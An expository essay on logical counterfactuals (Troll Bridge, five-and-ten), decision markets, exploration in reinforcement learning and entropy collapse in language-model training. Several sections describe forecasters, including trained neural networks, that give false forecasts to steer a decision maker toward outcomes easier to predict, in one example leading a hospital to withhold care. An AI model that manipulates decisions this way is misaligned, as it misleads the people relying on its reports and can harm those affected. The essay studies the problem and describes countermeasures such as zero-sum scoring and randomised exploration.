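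The program in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* is the Troll Bridge with different payoffs, and its action 1 corresponds to crossing. PA has a short proof that action 1 pays 0 and no proof that the agent won't take it, so the conjecture implies that 0 is the genuine payoff. By the same reasoning, it implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. Even someone who isn't sure what would have happened should be surprised that a theory implies this with certainty.

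The counterexample also works for an agent that considers only proofs up to length n. The proof of the wrong payoff is then roughly log n long. PA can also prove that the agent won't take action 1, by tracing the agent's search to the end, but any proof of this must be long. A short one would lead in a few more steps to a proof that action 1 pays 10, since anything follows from a false antecedent. The agent would find that proof and take action 1.

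The diagnosis given with the counterexample is that the argument reasons from effect to cause. It infers from the agent's action that its search must have succeeded, even though the search causes the action. This inference is logically valid, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Cutting links in a causal graph prevents this kind of inference, but nobody had a good way to do the same in logic.

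*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by adding what we believe to the premises. In the example, the premises are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These contradict each other, so every payoff can be proved from them, but some proofs are shorter than others. The payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the text of the universe program, while the payoff of 0 seems to need a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Comparing proof lengths therefore correctly favours 10. But Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version as well.

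### Is wading a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* restated the agent's reasoning in a way that sounds sane. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. It concludes that it had better not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She has let how foolish the move looks change her forecast of what would follow from it.

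After further discussion, Demski conceded part of the point. If you have an independent reason to think you make a certain move on bad days, you can reasonably expect to play badly after making it. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks foolish because you would play badly afterwards, and you would play badly because the move is foolish. A proof-search agent arguably has an independent reason. It can never prove that crossing is safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong with its logic. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk, so the probabilistic version is the stronger evidence of a mistake.

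Another commenter distinguished between the agent and an observer. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent uses the same inference to decide whether to cross, but it should consider only the effects of crossing.

Demski thinks the agent's error resembles the one that critics attribute to EDT in the Smoking Lesion problem. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency plays the role of the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. Proof-search agents and EDT agents both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed themselves taking it, and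 working out what follows. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original is set up. He has defended EDT against the chess objection, but says those defences don't work against Troll Bridge.

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory reply that the agent's action really controls whether PA is consistent, so the agent isn't reasoning badly and the troll is unfair. Demski agrees that this is the crux for proof-search agents. He doesn't expect anyone to meet such a troll, and uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals.

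Giving up the chicken rule would be a drastic response, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. An agent without the rule would need another way to reject spurious proofs, which Demski suggests might require a full account of logical counterfactuals.

### Letting counterfactuals disagree with proofs

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can cross. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates actions with a separate notion of counterfactual, whether or not that notion is based on physical causes. Such an agent can have a proof that crossing yields −10 and still estimate that crossing *would* yield 10. A proof that crossing is bad therefore doesn't stop it from crossing, so the premise needed to apply Löb's theorem is missing.

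Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for CDT. Demski was unconvinced for a long time because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct, but he came to think that the question might be misplaced. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs about the weather to fit together, so that, for example, the chances of rain and no rain add up to 1, but it doesn't determine what those beliefs should be. Counterfactuals may be subjective in the same way, so that a theory of them needs only rules of coherence. One such rule is that if the agent takes the action, whatever it believed would happen as a result must happen.

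On its own, this rule permits too much. Demski argues that any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. The two kinds of expectation should therefore agree. But an agent that *calculates* its counterfactuals from its conditional expectations, as an EDT agent does, won't cross the bridge.

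He proposes that an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in fact but not by definition. Suppose an agent's expected payoff for crossing is 10 on both. If it had a proof that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, so it would still cross. It would be crossing for a good reason, and the payoff would be 10. A proof that crossing is bad therefore wouldn't make crossing bad, so the Löbian argument fails. The agent never gets the proof, and its two expectations stay equal.

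The troll could adapt by punishing any agent whose expectations would disagree in this way. Demski replied that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does. Since EDT doesn't cross either, nobody could cross safely, and wading would no longer be a mistake. A commenter worried instead that if the agent's counterfactual reasoning has enough in common with ordinary logic, a troll can punish inconsistencies in that reasoning, and the original proof works again. Demski called this a serious concern and said that his kind of agent could still fail if it started with the wrong beliefs.

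Demski had not constructed such an agent, and one difficulty is how it would learn. In his version of Newcomb's problem, one box always holds $1 and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent takes one box and receives $10. If it mostly believes that its choice can't affect the contents, it concludes that taking both would have paid $11. The market doesn't cancel a bet on a counterfactual when the agent takes the other action, but nothing the agent observes will settle the bet either. The price can therefore stay wrong, near $11, as long as the agent keeps taking one box, and Demski could find no way for a trader with the correct view to profit. He considered going back to bets that the market cancels, but designing them so that they don't respond to a proof that crossing is bad.

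Agents that don't respect logic may not need any of this. In the comments on the 2021 post, a researcher in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, asked for a simple scenario in which such an agent would fail because it doesn't respect logic. Demski had none, and said he wasn't claiming that such an agent is defective. He found it plausible that infra-Bayesian and reinforcement-learning algorithms cross the bridge without trouble, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that leads them to fail there. But he also expected a highly capable agent trained in this way to reason logically inside, even if its training algorithm doesn't mention logic. The algorithm wouldn't explain how that internal reasoning avoids the proof. The researcher suggested studying the bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know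 what the result would be.

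## Forecasts about decisions that are never taken

Someone who has to choose between two options can ask a forecaster what each would pay, then take the one with the higher forecast. The forecaster may be a person, a market or a machine, and it doesn't need to prove anything or have access to its own source code. But the decision maker can check only the forecast for the option she takes.

Suppose the first option pays 5, the second pays 10, and she rewards the forecaster for accuracy. An honest forecaster says "5 and 10", so she takes the second option, receives 10 and pays the full reward. A forecaster who says "5 and 3" earns the same reward, because she takes the first option and receives 5 as predicted. She never finds out what the second option would have paid, so the forecaster can repeat the false 3 for years with a perfect record.

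As in the five-and-ten problem, the false forecast prevents the action that would test it. But nothing forces the forecaster to make this error. Löb's theorem guarantees that Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the five once its search is long enough, whereas this forecaster could switch to the true forecast of 10 and receive the same reward.

When outcomes are uncertain, lying can earn a forecaster more reward than honesty. Suppose the second option pays either 20 or 0 with equal probability, so it is still worth 10 on average. A common scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A certain and correct forecast scores 0, and any other forecast scores less. This rule is *strictly proper*, which means that only an honest forecast gets the highest expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect what happens.

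In this example, the forecaster scores better by steering the decision maker to the option that is easier to predict. If it honestly reports a 50 percent probability of the payoff of 20, she takes the second option and the forecaster scores −0.69. If it reports only 20 percent, the second option seems to be worth 4, so she takes the first and the forecaster scores 0.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. Patients of a certain type have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. Death without the care is easier to predict than survival with it, which has an 80 percent chance, so a forecaster can expect a higher score if the hospital withholds the care. To maximise its score, it forecasts a 90 percent chance of death without the care and an even higher chance with it. The hospital withholds the care and 90 percent of the patients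 die, which matches the only forecast that anyone can check.

### What a scoring rule can and can't do

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem extends beyond the logarithmic rule. As Hudson states their result, if the decision maker always follows the highest forecast, no symmetric scoring rule gives a single forecaster incentives that guarantee the decision maker her preferred option. A symmetric rule rewards only accuracy, regardless of which outcomes the decision maker likes.

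Decision markets, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, have the same weakness. People bet on what would follow from each option, and the organiser cancels the bets on options that nobody takes. Garrabrant's pessimist lost nothing by being wrong because its bets were also cancelled, but a trader in a decision market may profit from misleading people. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60 percent chance and B an 80 percent chance, but an expert knows that the right figures are 70 and 80. The market pays for improving a forecast, so the expert can earn money only on A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has an incentive to pretend that B is incompetent and push B's figure below 70, so that the manager hires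 A.

Chen and colleagues proved that honesty can be strictly best for every forecast if and only if every option has some chance of being taken. To see why every option needs some chance, imagine two experts who agree about everything except an option that the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given report would earn both the same expected score, since their disagreement can't affect it. They therefore can't each do strictly better by reporting their own opinion than by reporting the other's.

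The fix is to take every option with some probability and divide each score by the probability of the option taken. In the example above, suppose the decision maker takes the option with the higher forecast 99 percent of the time and the other option 1 percent of the time. If a forecaster understates the second option, that forecast is still tested in about one decision in a hundred, and its score is multiplied by 100. The average penalty is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for an honest forecast. Steering the decision maker no longer helps the forecaster, because the larger multiplier makes up for the rarer tests.

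This is another form of exploration, with adjusted payments. The decision maker must sometimes take the worse option, and the less often she does, the larger the payments she must be ready to make. Her worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability of taking that option approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option at random, and that a machine-learning system would need enormous amounts of data to learn from very rare trials.

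With banknotes, a cheaper solution is to pay the forecaster a commission. A forecaster who receives a tenth of whatever the decision maker gets will want her to take the ten. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a scoring rule can reward both a good choice and an accurate forecast of the option taken. But when the decision maker simply follows the forecasts, no such rule can make it strictly best to forecast honestly about the option she doesn't take. A commission also requires her to say what every outcome is worth to her, which is easy for dollars, but Hudson regards it as one of the famously hard parts of making AI systems do what people want.

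### Paying forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution keeps the symmetric scoring rule but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so one can gain only if another loses. If the decision maker moves to an option that is easier to predict, equally accurate forecasters all score higher by the same amount, so their rewards don't change and they have no reason to steer her toward that option.

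Two forecasters might still agree on a false value. To prevent this, the decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Suppose both forecasters give the 20 a probability of 20 percent. She takes the first option, both have predicted it correctly, and each earns 0. If one of them switches to an honest 50 percent, she takes the second option. The honest forecaster's expected score is then −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 and the other loses 0.22. Agreeing to overstate the first option fails too, because either forecaster could report it honestly and outscore the other without changing her choice.

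Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth. Among symmetric rules, only a zero-sum rule of this kind can achieve this whatever her preferences are. Hudson concludes that such honest forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

The forecasts for the options she doesn't take may still be wrong. Both forecasters could say that taking the five yields 3, and neither would lose by it. Like Slepnev's later proof-search agent, the method removes the false conditionals that would change the choice and leaves the harmless ones. Hudson also gives a rule under which the decision maker always picks an option that the forecasters disagree about, which makes honesty strictly best for every option. But under that rule, even a tiny error by one forecaster can make her pick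 an arbitrary option.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption, since the usual reason to consult several forecasters is that they know different things.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random weights, determined how likely each outcome was after each action. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions whose forecast outcomes it liked best, but gave every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson trained the forecasting networks for accuracy and deliberately gave them an incentive to manipulate the decision by letting the training take account of how a forecast changed it.

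Networks trained without the zero-sum payment became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With the zero-sum payment, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Hudson's explanation of the decline is that the worse a network's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the network to prevent that action. Training also worked against corrections that would have made the action more likely to be chosen. This explanation closely resembles a spurious counterfactual.

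In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the incentive reduced the manipulation, but it fell faster and further when two slightly different forecasts from the same network competed against each other. The results barely changed with another scoring rule or more than two forecasters. Nobody has shown that the method works on real data.

An ordinary forecasting model trained on past records has no such incentive, because its forecasts can't affect what has already happened. Hudson lists ways such an incentive might arise anyway. For example, a model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models are most accurate in use.

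### The dispute over futarchy

A public argument in 2025 about futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, concerned a different problem, which arises even if every trader is honest. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these markets estimate what to expect on *learning* that someone made a decision, whereas a decision maker needs to know what the decision would cause. Anders_H had made the same objection in a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

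Suppose traders think a company would do slightly better under a new chief executive, but suspect that the chair would fire the current one only out of a hatred that would also lead her to damage the company. Bets that count only if she fires him will trade at a low price, although firing him would help. If she kept him because of that price, she would make the same mistake as Eve in the Cosmic Ray Problem, where taking the $100 was a sign of something bad that it didn't cause.

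The problem can persist even when the market itself makes the decision. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel the bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect someone to find out which kind of coin B is will pay more for B, because if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

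Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market, and coin B's type was to be revealed a day before the close. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders pushed coin B to about 90 percent. They knew the coin's type by the close, so the final prices were sound.

Dynomight then described a version in which the final prices can be wrong too. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the truth comes out. Before either happens, a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, because traders get a refund in half of the cases in which the coin is bad. If the market closes first, the organiser flips coin B and gives up one percentage point. Experience wouldn't expose the error, because over many such markets about 74 percent of the contracts on coin B that aren't cancelled would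 pay out, as the price implied. The forecast is accurate but the choice is wrong, as it was for the agent that relied on a truthful but misleading module. Here, though, the error is in the opposite direction, because cancellation makes coin B look too good.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices are badly biased in both versions. He blamed the arrival of new information after traders set the prices but before someone decides, and his advice was "Don't do that." If the time of the decision is uncertain, the organiser can run a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommended letting insiders trade and randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals the market accepts.

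*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later reply, argues that the bias persists even when the market makes the decision and no outsider has private information. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that a market would approve such waste only when the economy is strong, contracts that depend on approval will be worth more, so the market approves the bull. The belief is self-fulfilling, and a trader who prices only the harm done by the statue loses money. Whether this can happen depends on whether approval gives traders information that prices don't already reflect. Hanson argues that it needn't if the market is well run, but the reply claims that it will whenever knowledge about the economy is scattered among many traders.

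The evidence so far doesn't decide between them. The reply cites internal markets at Ford on which car features customers would like. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied, perhaps because traders reasoned that any feature worth testing must have some merit. But some of those features never reached customers, and Ford may have cancelled the bets on them, which makes the record hard to interpret. On Manifold, a crowd that used a decision market to choose its moves beat one opponent 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, but random play would win half of such matches.

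Random decisions don't easily solve the problem either. According to the reply, deciding 5 percent of cases by a coin flip would leave 95 percent of the correlation between approval and a strong economy in place. Bets could instead count *only* when a coin flip makes the decision, but a rich manipulator could then hold a false price at little risk. In the reply's example, a bad contractor bids for public work when 1 percent of decisions are random and officials otherwise follow the market 80 percent of the time. If the contractor keeps its own price above a better rival's, it wins the work about 79 percent of the time and loses its bets only 0.5 percent of the time. It could therefore afford to stake almost 160 times the value of the contract. An honest trader would have to match that money to correct the price, and would almost always get it back without a profit.

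## A reinforcement learner that stops trying the better action

A reinforcement learner takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour, so nobody has to supply a forecast or a proof. But it receives rewards only for the actions it takes, so its evidence has the same gap as that of a market that cancels bets on actions not taken.

The simplest kind to analyse is a value learner, which keeps an estimate of what each action pays. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward:

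new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · reward.

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the estimates start at 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. The greedy learner takes the five and receives 5, which matches its estimate, so neither estimate changes. It does the same in every later round, each time getting 5 less than if it had taken the ten. The estimate of 0 is self-confirming, like the price that Garrabrant's pessimist kept at 1 cent.

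The false estimate can also come from bad luck. For example, the ten could be replaced with a ticket that pays 20 or 0 with equal probability, and the learner's estimate of its value could start at 6. With a learning rate of one half, a learner that gets 0 on its first try lowers the estimate to 3 and never chooses the ticket again. This happens to half of all such learners, although the ticket is worth twice as much as the five on average.

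Exploration corrects both errors. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with a small probability ε it takes another action. With a learning rate of one half, its first trial of the ten raises the estimate from 0 to 5, equal to its estimate for the five. A second trial raises it to 7.5, and the learner switches to the ten. If ε is 1 percent, two trials take about 200 rounds on average.

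Designers usually reduce exploration over time, because once the learner has switched to the ten, exploring only loses money. If they reduce it too fast, the learner may never switch. A learner that explores with probability 1/n in round n will try the ten as often as it needs to, but one that explores with probability 1/n² will try it fewer than two times on average, however long it runs. A *softmax* learner, which takes actions with high estimates more often, has the same problem. The lower its "temperature", the more strongly it favours those actions. With estimates of 5 and 0, it takes the ten about once in 150 rounds at a temperature of 1, and about once in 22,000 rounds at a temperature of 0.5.

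### A learner with no estimate to correct

A policy-gradient learner stores the probability of taking each bill, not an estimate of the bill's value. It raises the probability of actions that earned more than average and lowers the probability of the others. Most reinforcement learning for language models works roughly like this.

If the learner takes the ten with probability p, the average update towards the ten is proportional to 5p(1 − p). This is never negative, so on average the learner moves towards the ten. But its value falls from 1.25 when p is one half to about 0.005 when p is one in a thousand.

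In practice, the learner estimates this push from a small group of trials. When p is one in a thousand, 99.2 percent of groups of eight contain only fives. Every trial in such a group earns exactly the group's average reward, so the probabilities don't change. Unlike the value learner, which had a false number for the ten that a designer could find and correct, this learner has no estimate of the ten's value. It keeps taking the five because it almost never samples anything else.

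### The learner at the bridge

Neither learner looks for proofs, so the Löbian argument at the Troll Bridge doesn't apply to them. But a troll that punishes exploratory crossings can still keep them from learning that crossing on purpose is safe.

Demski argues in *Troll Bridge* that this isn't a true instance of the problem. A learner whose starting estimate for crossing is high enough "happily crosses all the time", whereas the logical agent becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion, whatever it believed at first. He also considers a stricter troll, which blows up the bridge unless the learner already has a record of good crossings. No learner can build up such a record, so they all fail. Demski finds this uninteresting, because there is nothing wrong with avoiding an action that turns out badly every time.

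The numbers mostly support him. Suppose the reward is 0 for wading, 10 for a safe crossing and −10 for an explosion, and the learning rate is one half. A learner whose estimate for crossing starts at 5 will cross, and two safe crossings raise the estimate to 7.5 and then 8.75. A learner whose estimate starts at −1 wades, and its first exploratory crossing ends in an explosion that lowers the estimate to −5.5.

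But a good start isn't always enough. Suppose the learner explores by flipping a coin, as Demski's logical agent did. It will sometimes cross in an exploratory round even though it would have crossed anyway, and the troll will blow up the bridge. One explosion lowers the estimate for crossing from 8.75 to −0.625, which is worse than wading. From then on, the learner crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time, so the estimate never recovers. With a learning rate of one tenth, it would take about seven explosions in a row to make crossing look worse than wading. A learner that explores only by taking the action it doesn't currently favour avoids the danger, because it never crosses to explore while it favours crossing.

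So the failure depends on the learning rate and exploration method as well as the starting estimates. A designer can change all of these, which supports Demski's main point that the failure isn't inevitable. His comparison with fire fits the stricter troll better than the first one. With the first troll, the learner's low estimate is accurate for exploratory crossings but wrong for deliberate ones.

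### Rewards that depend on the learner's habits

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value learners whose rewards depend on both the action they take and their policy, which is the set of probabilities with which they choose actions. Its main example is a self-driving car. If the car tests cautious driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days these are and treat it normally. Once they know that this type of car is always cautious, they cut it off, so caution slows the car more than the test suggested.

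Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every action the learner takes under it has the highest expected reward available, given that the learner is following that policy. The result assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the long run and that its estimates become accurate for every action, which normally requires the learner to keep exploring.

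With the two bills, always taking the ten is the only strongly ratifiable policy, so a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on the five. If exploration stops, a weaker condition applies, which requires only that the actions the policy takes be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking the five, because it takes no other action to compare with.

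The Troll Bridge fits this framework if the bridge holds with probability p, where p is the learner's probability of crossing. Crossing is then worth 20p − 10 on average. Always crossing, always wading, and crossing half the time are all strongly ratifiable. The theorem therefore allows a learner to end up either always crossing or always wading, as Demski's argument would suggest.

In Newcomb's problem, exploration leads the learner to the smaller reward, as it did for Garrabrant's exploring agent. In Bell and colleagues' version, the first box always contains 5, and the second contains 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking only the second box. Always taking only the second box earns 10 per round, and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the second box contains, taking both pays 5 more, so only taking both is strongly ratifiable, and a learner that keeps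 exploring can settle only on that policy. A learner that stopped exploring early could keep taking only the second box and earning 10.

Here too, the difficulty disappears if the predictor can foresee exploratory choices. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for AI systems, since these can choose pseudo-randomly while someone with their source code works out the probabilities.

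Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and survives only if Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, goes to the other one. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. At any moment, an ε-greedy learner is more likely to choose one city than the other, so it can't settle on this policy. A softmax learner can mix its choices, and in a variant with unequal payoffs it reliably found the right mixture when its temperature fell slowly enough.

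Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which this doesn't work. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, but a softmax learner that comes close to this policy moves away again. They proved that under certain conditions the learner almost surely never settles. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss costs 10 and a win earns 1, their simulated ε-greedy learners cycled between the moves in longer and longer periods. They believe the cycling would never end, but didn't prove it.

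### Work since 2021

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) independently considered environments that can simulate the learner and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and propose measuring its self-reflection by its performance in them.

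An agent can avoid the result on ratifiable policies by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that scores each policy by its worst expected result among the possibilities it considers. In their Newcomb's problem, with boxes worth $1 and $10, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 55 percent accurate, which is the best policy. This shows that scoring policies leads to the right choice when the agent has a correct model of the problem. But they gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learner could discover from its rewards that its policy affects the prediction.

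Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient learners for later work. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment with one, the language model Kimi K2.6. Researchers told the model it was playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15.

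If 15 answers cooperate and one defects, the defecting answer scores 2 and the others score about 0.87 each. Training therefore makes defection more likely, although a model that always cooperated would earn 1 and one that always defected would earn 0. If all 16 answers cooperate, they get the same score and training changes nothing, but a single defection is enough to start making cooperation less likely.

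After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory (CDT) the correct theory when asked directly. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers changed from favouring only evidential decision theory (EDT) to favouring only CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setup to make the effect easy to detect, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

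### What language models stop trying

Reinforcement training of language models often uses problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program grades them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and other attempts less likely. The model's attempts therefore become more alike. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. A steep fall in entropy is called entropy collapse.

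*What Broke & Why* (2026) records a typical case, in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Performance and entropy are closely linked. According to an empirical formula in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), the reward R rises as the entropy H falls:

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. When the entropy reaches zero, the reward reaches its ceiling of b − a. Making the model sample more randomly delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

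Low entropy isn't necessarily bad, since a learner that has found the ten should stop trying the five. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that results conflict, and that lower entropy improved performance in some studies. Checking whether training has lost better solutions requires looking for solutions that the model used to reach and no longer does.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, did this with Countdown puzzles, in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles. Between training steps 50 and 275, the chance that a single attempt was correct rose from 5.1 to 28.5 percent, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found at least once fell from 33.7 to 11.1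 percent.

The model could still complete most of the solutions it had stopped trying if it was given the opening. The researchers looked at 28 ways of starting a solution that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied one of these openings (for instance, "Let me try: 4 *"), the step-275 model completed a correct solution 53 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the step-50 model.

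A model that stops using one correct solution loses no reward if it still uses another that earns the same. In a second example from Zhou and Li, before training, a model sometimes solved a word problem about cookies by working backwards. After training, it never did so in 64 attempts, but it still solved the problem with an equation. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found a similar narrowing in programming, where the number of problems a model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

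The loss matters when no other correct solution replaces the one the model stopped trying. In the Countdown experiment, the model solved 91 puzzles at step 50. At step 275 it could no longer solve 33 of them, even with 2,048 attempts each, and it solved no new ones. It still solved 38.5 percent of puzzles within 256 attempts, compared with 22.8 percent for the untrained model, but the untrained model rarely gave its answer in the required format.

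Two studies looked for the same kind of loss on mathematics problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a model through 20 passes over its training problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, compared a model before and after training. The table shows their results beside those of Zhou and Li, with each entry giving the percentage of problems solved at the start and end of the comparison.

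| Study and comparison | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li, Countdown, steps 50 to 275 | 5.1 → 28.5 | 59.6 → 38.5 (256 attempts) |
| Chen and colleagues, passes 5 to 20 | 37.3 → 37.7 | 75.2 → 70.6 (256 attempts) |
| Zhou, before and after training | 10.2 → 25.1 | 69.1 → 68.3 (256 attempts) |
| Zhou and Li, mathematics, before and after training | 37.9 → 51.0 | 75.4 → 76.0 (64 attempts) |

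The first two rows show clear losses. The drop in the third is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the fourth shows no loss, although the model's first steps became much less varied. Gains and losses can also partly cancel out in the totals. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable.

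Zhou attributes the losses mainly to problems that the untrained model rarely solved. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92.3 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing about the problem from such a group. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same network and may make the rare solution even rarer before the model has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

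The starting point therefore matters here, as it did at the bridge. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a poor method sometimes reaches the right answer by luck. Training leads the model to the correct method if the untrained model chooses it often enough, and otherwise reinforces the poor one.

Changes to the training can prevent much of the loss. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems for which all eight of its current attempts had failed. On difficult tests, it then solved more problems within 256 attempts than the untrained model did. Zhou used ordinary training except on problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts, where training only kept the model close to its original behaviour. The trained model solved 29.0 percent of problems in one attempt and 73.0 percent within 256,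 in both cases more than the untrained model or a model given only ordinary training.

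## A predictive model that misjudges its own next moves

A designer can also build an agent without rewarding it, by training a model to predict what other agents did. For example, recordings of a skilled driver form a sequence of observations and actions. The model learns how probable each next item is, given everything before it. To make the model drive, the designer samples an action from the model's probabilities for the driver's next action, carries it out and adds it to the sequence. The model then predicts the next item from the longer sequence. Language models write text this way, one word or part of a word at a time.

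Experts chose all the actions in the recordings, but when the model acts, the sequence contains actions that the model chose. This can cause two errors. In an auto-suggestive delusion, the model treats its own action as evidence about hidden facts. In predictor-policy incoherence, it predicts that it will later act as the experts did, although it will act differently.

### Treating its own action as evidence

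*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the delusion with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. The recorded expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model's data show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

The model makes no mistakes as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

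Suppose the model now does the choosing. It picks box 1 at random, adds this to the sequence, and again predicts a prize with certainty:

P(prize | box 1) = 1.

The true probability is one half, and the model would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2.

The repair is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. This cuts the link between the prize's location and the choice of box, so choosing box 1 leaves the probabilities of the two arrangements as they were:

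P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

The model still updates as usual on what it observes inside the box. It can learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

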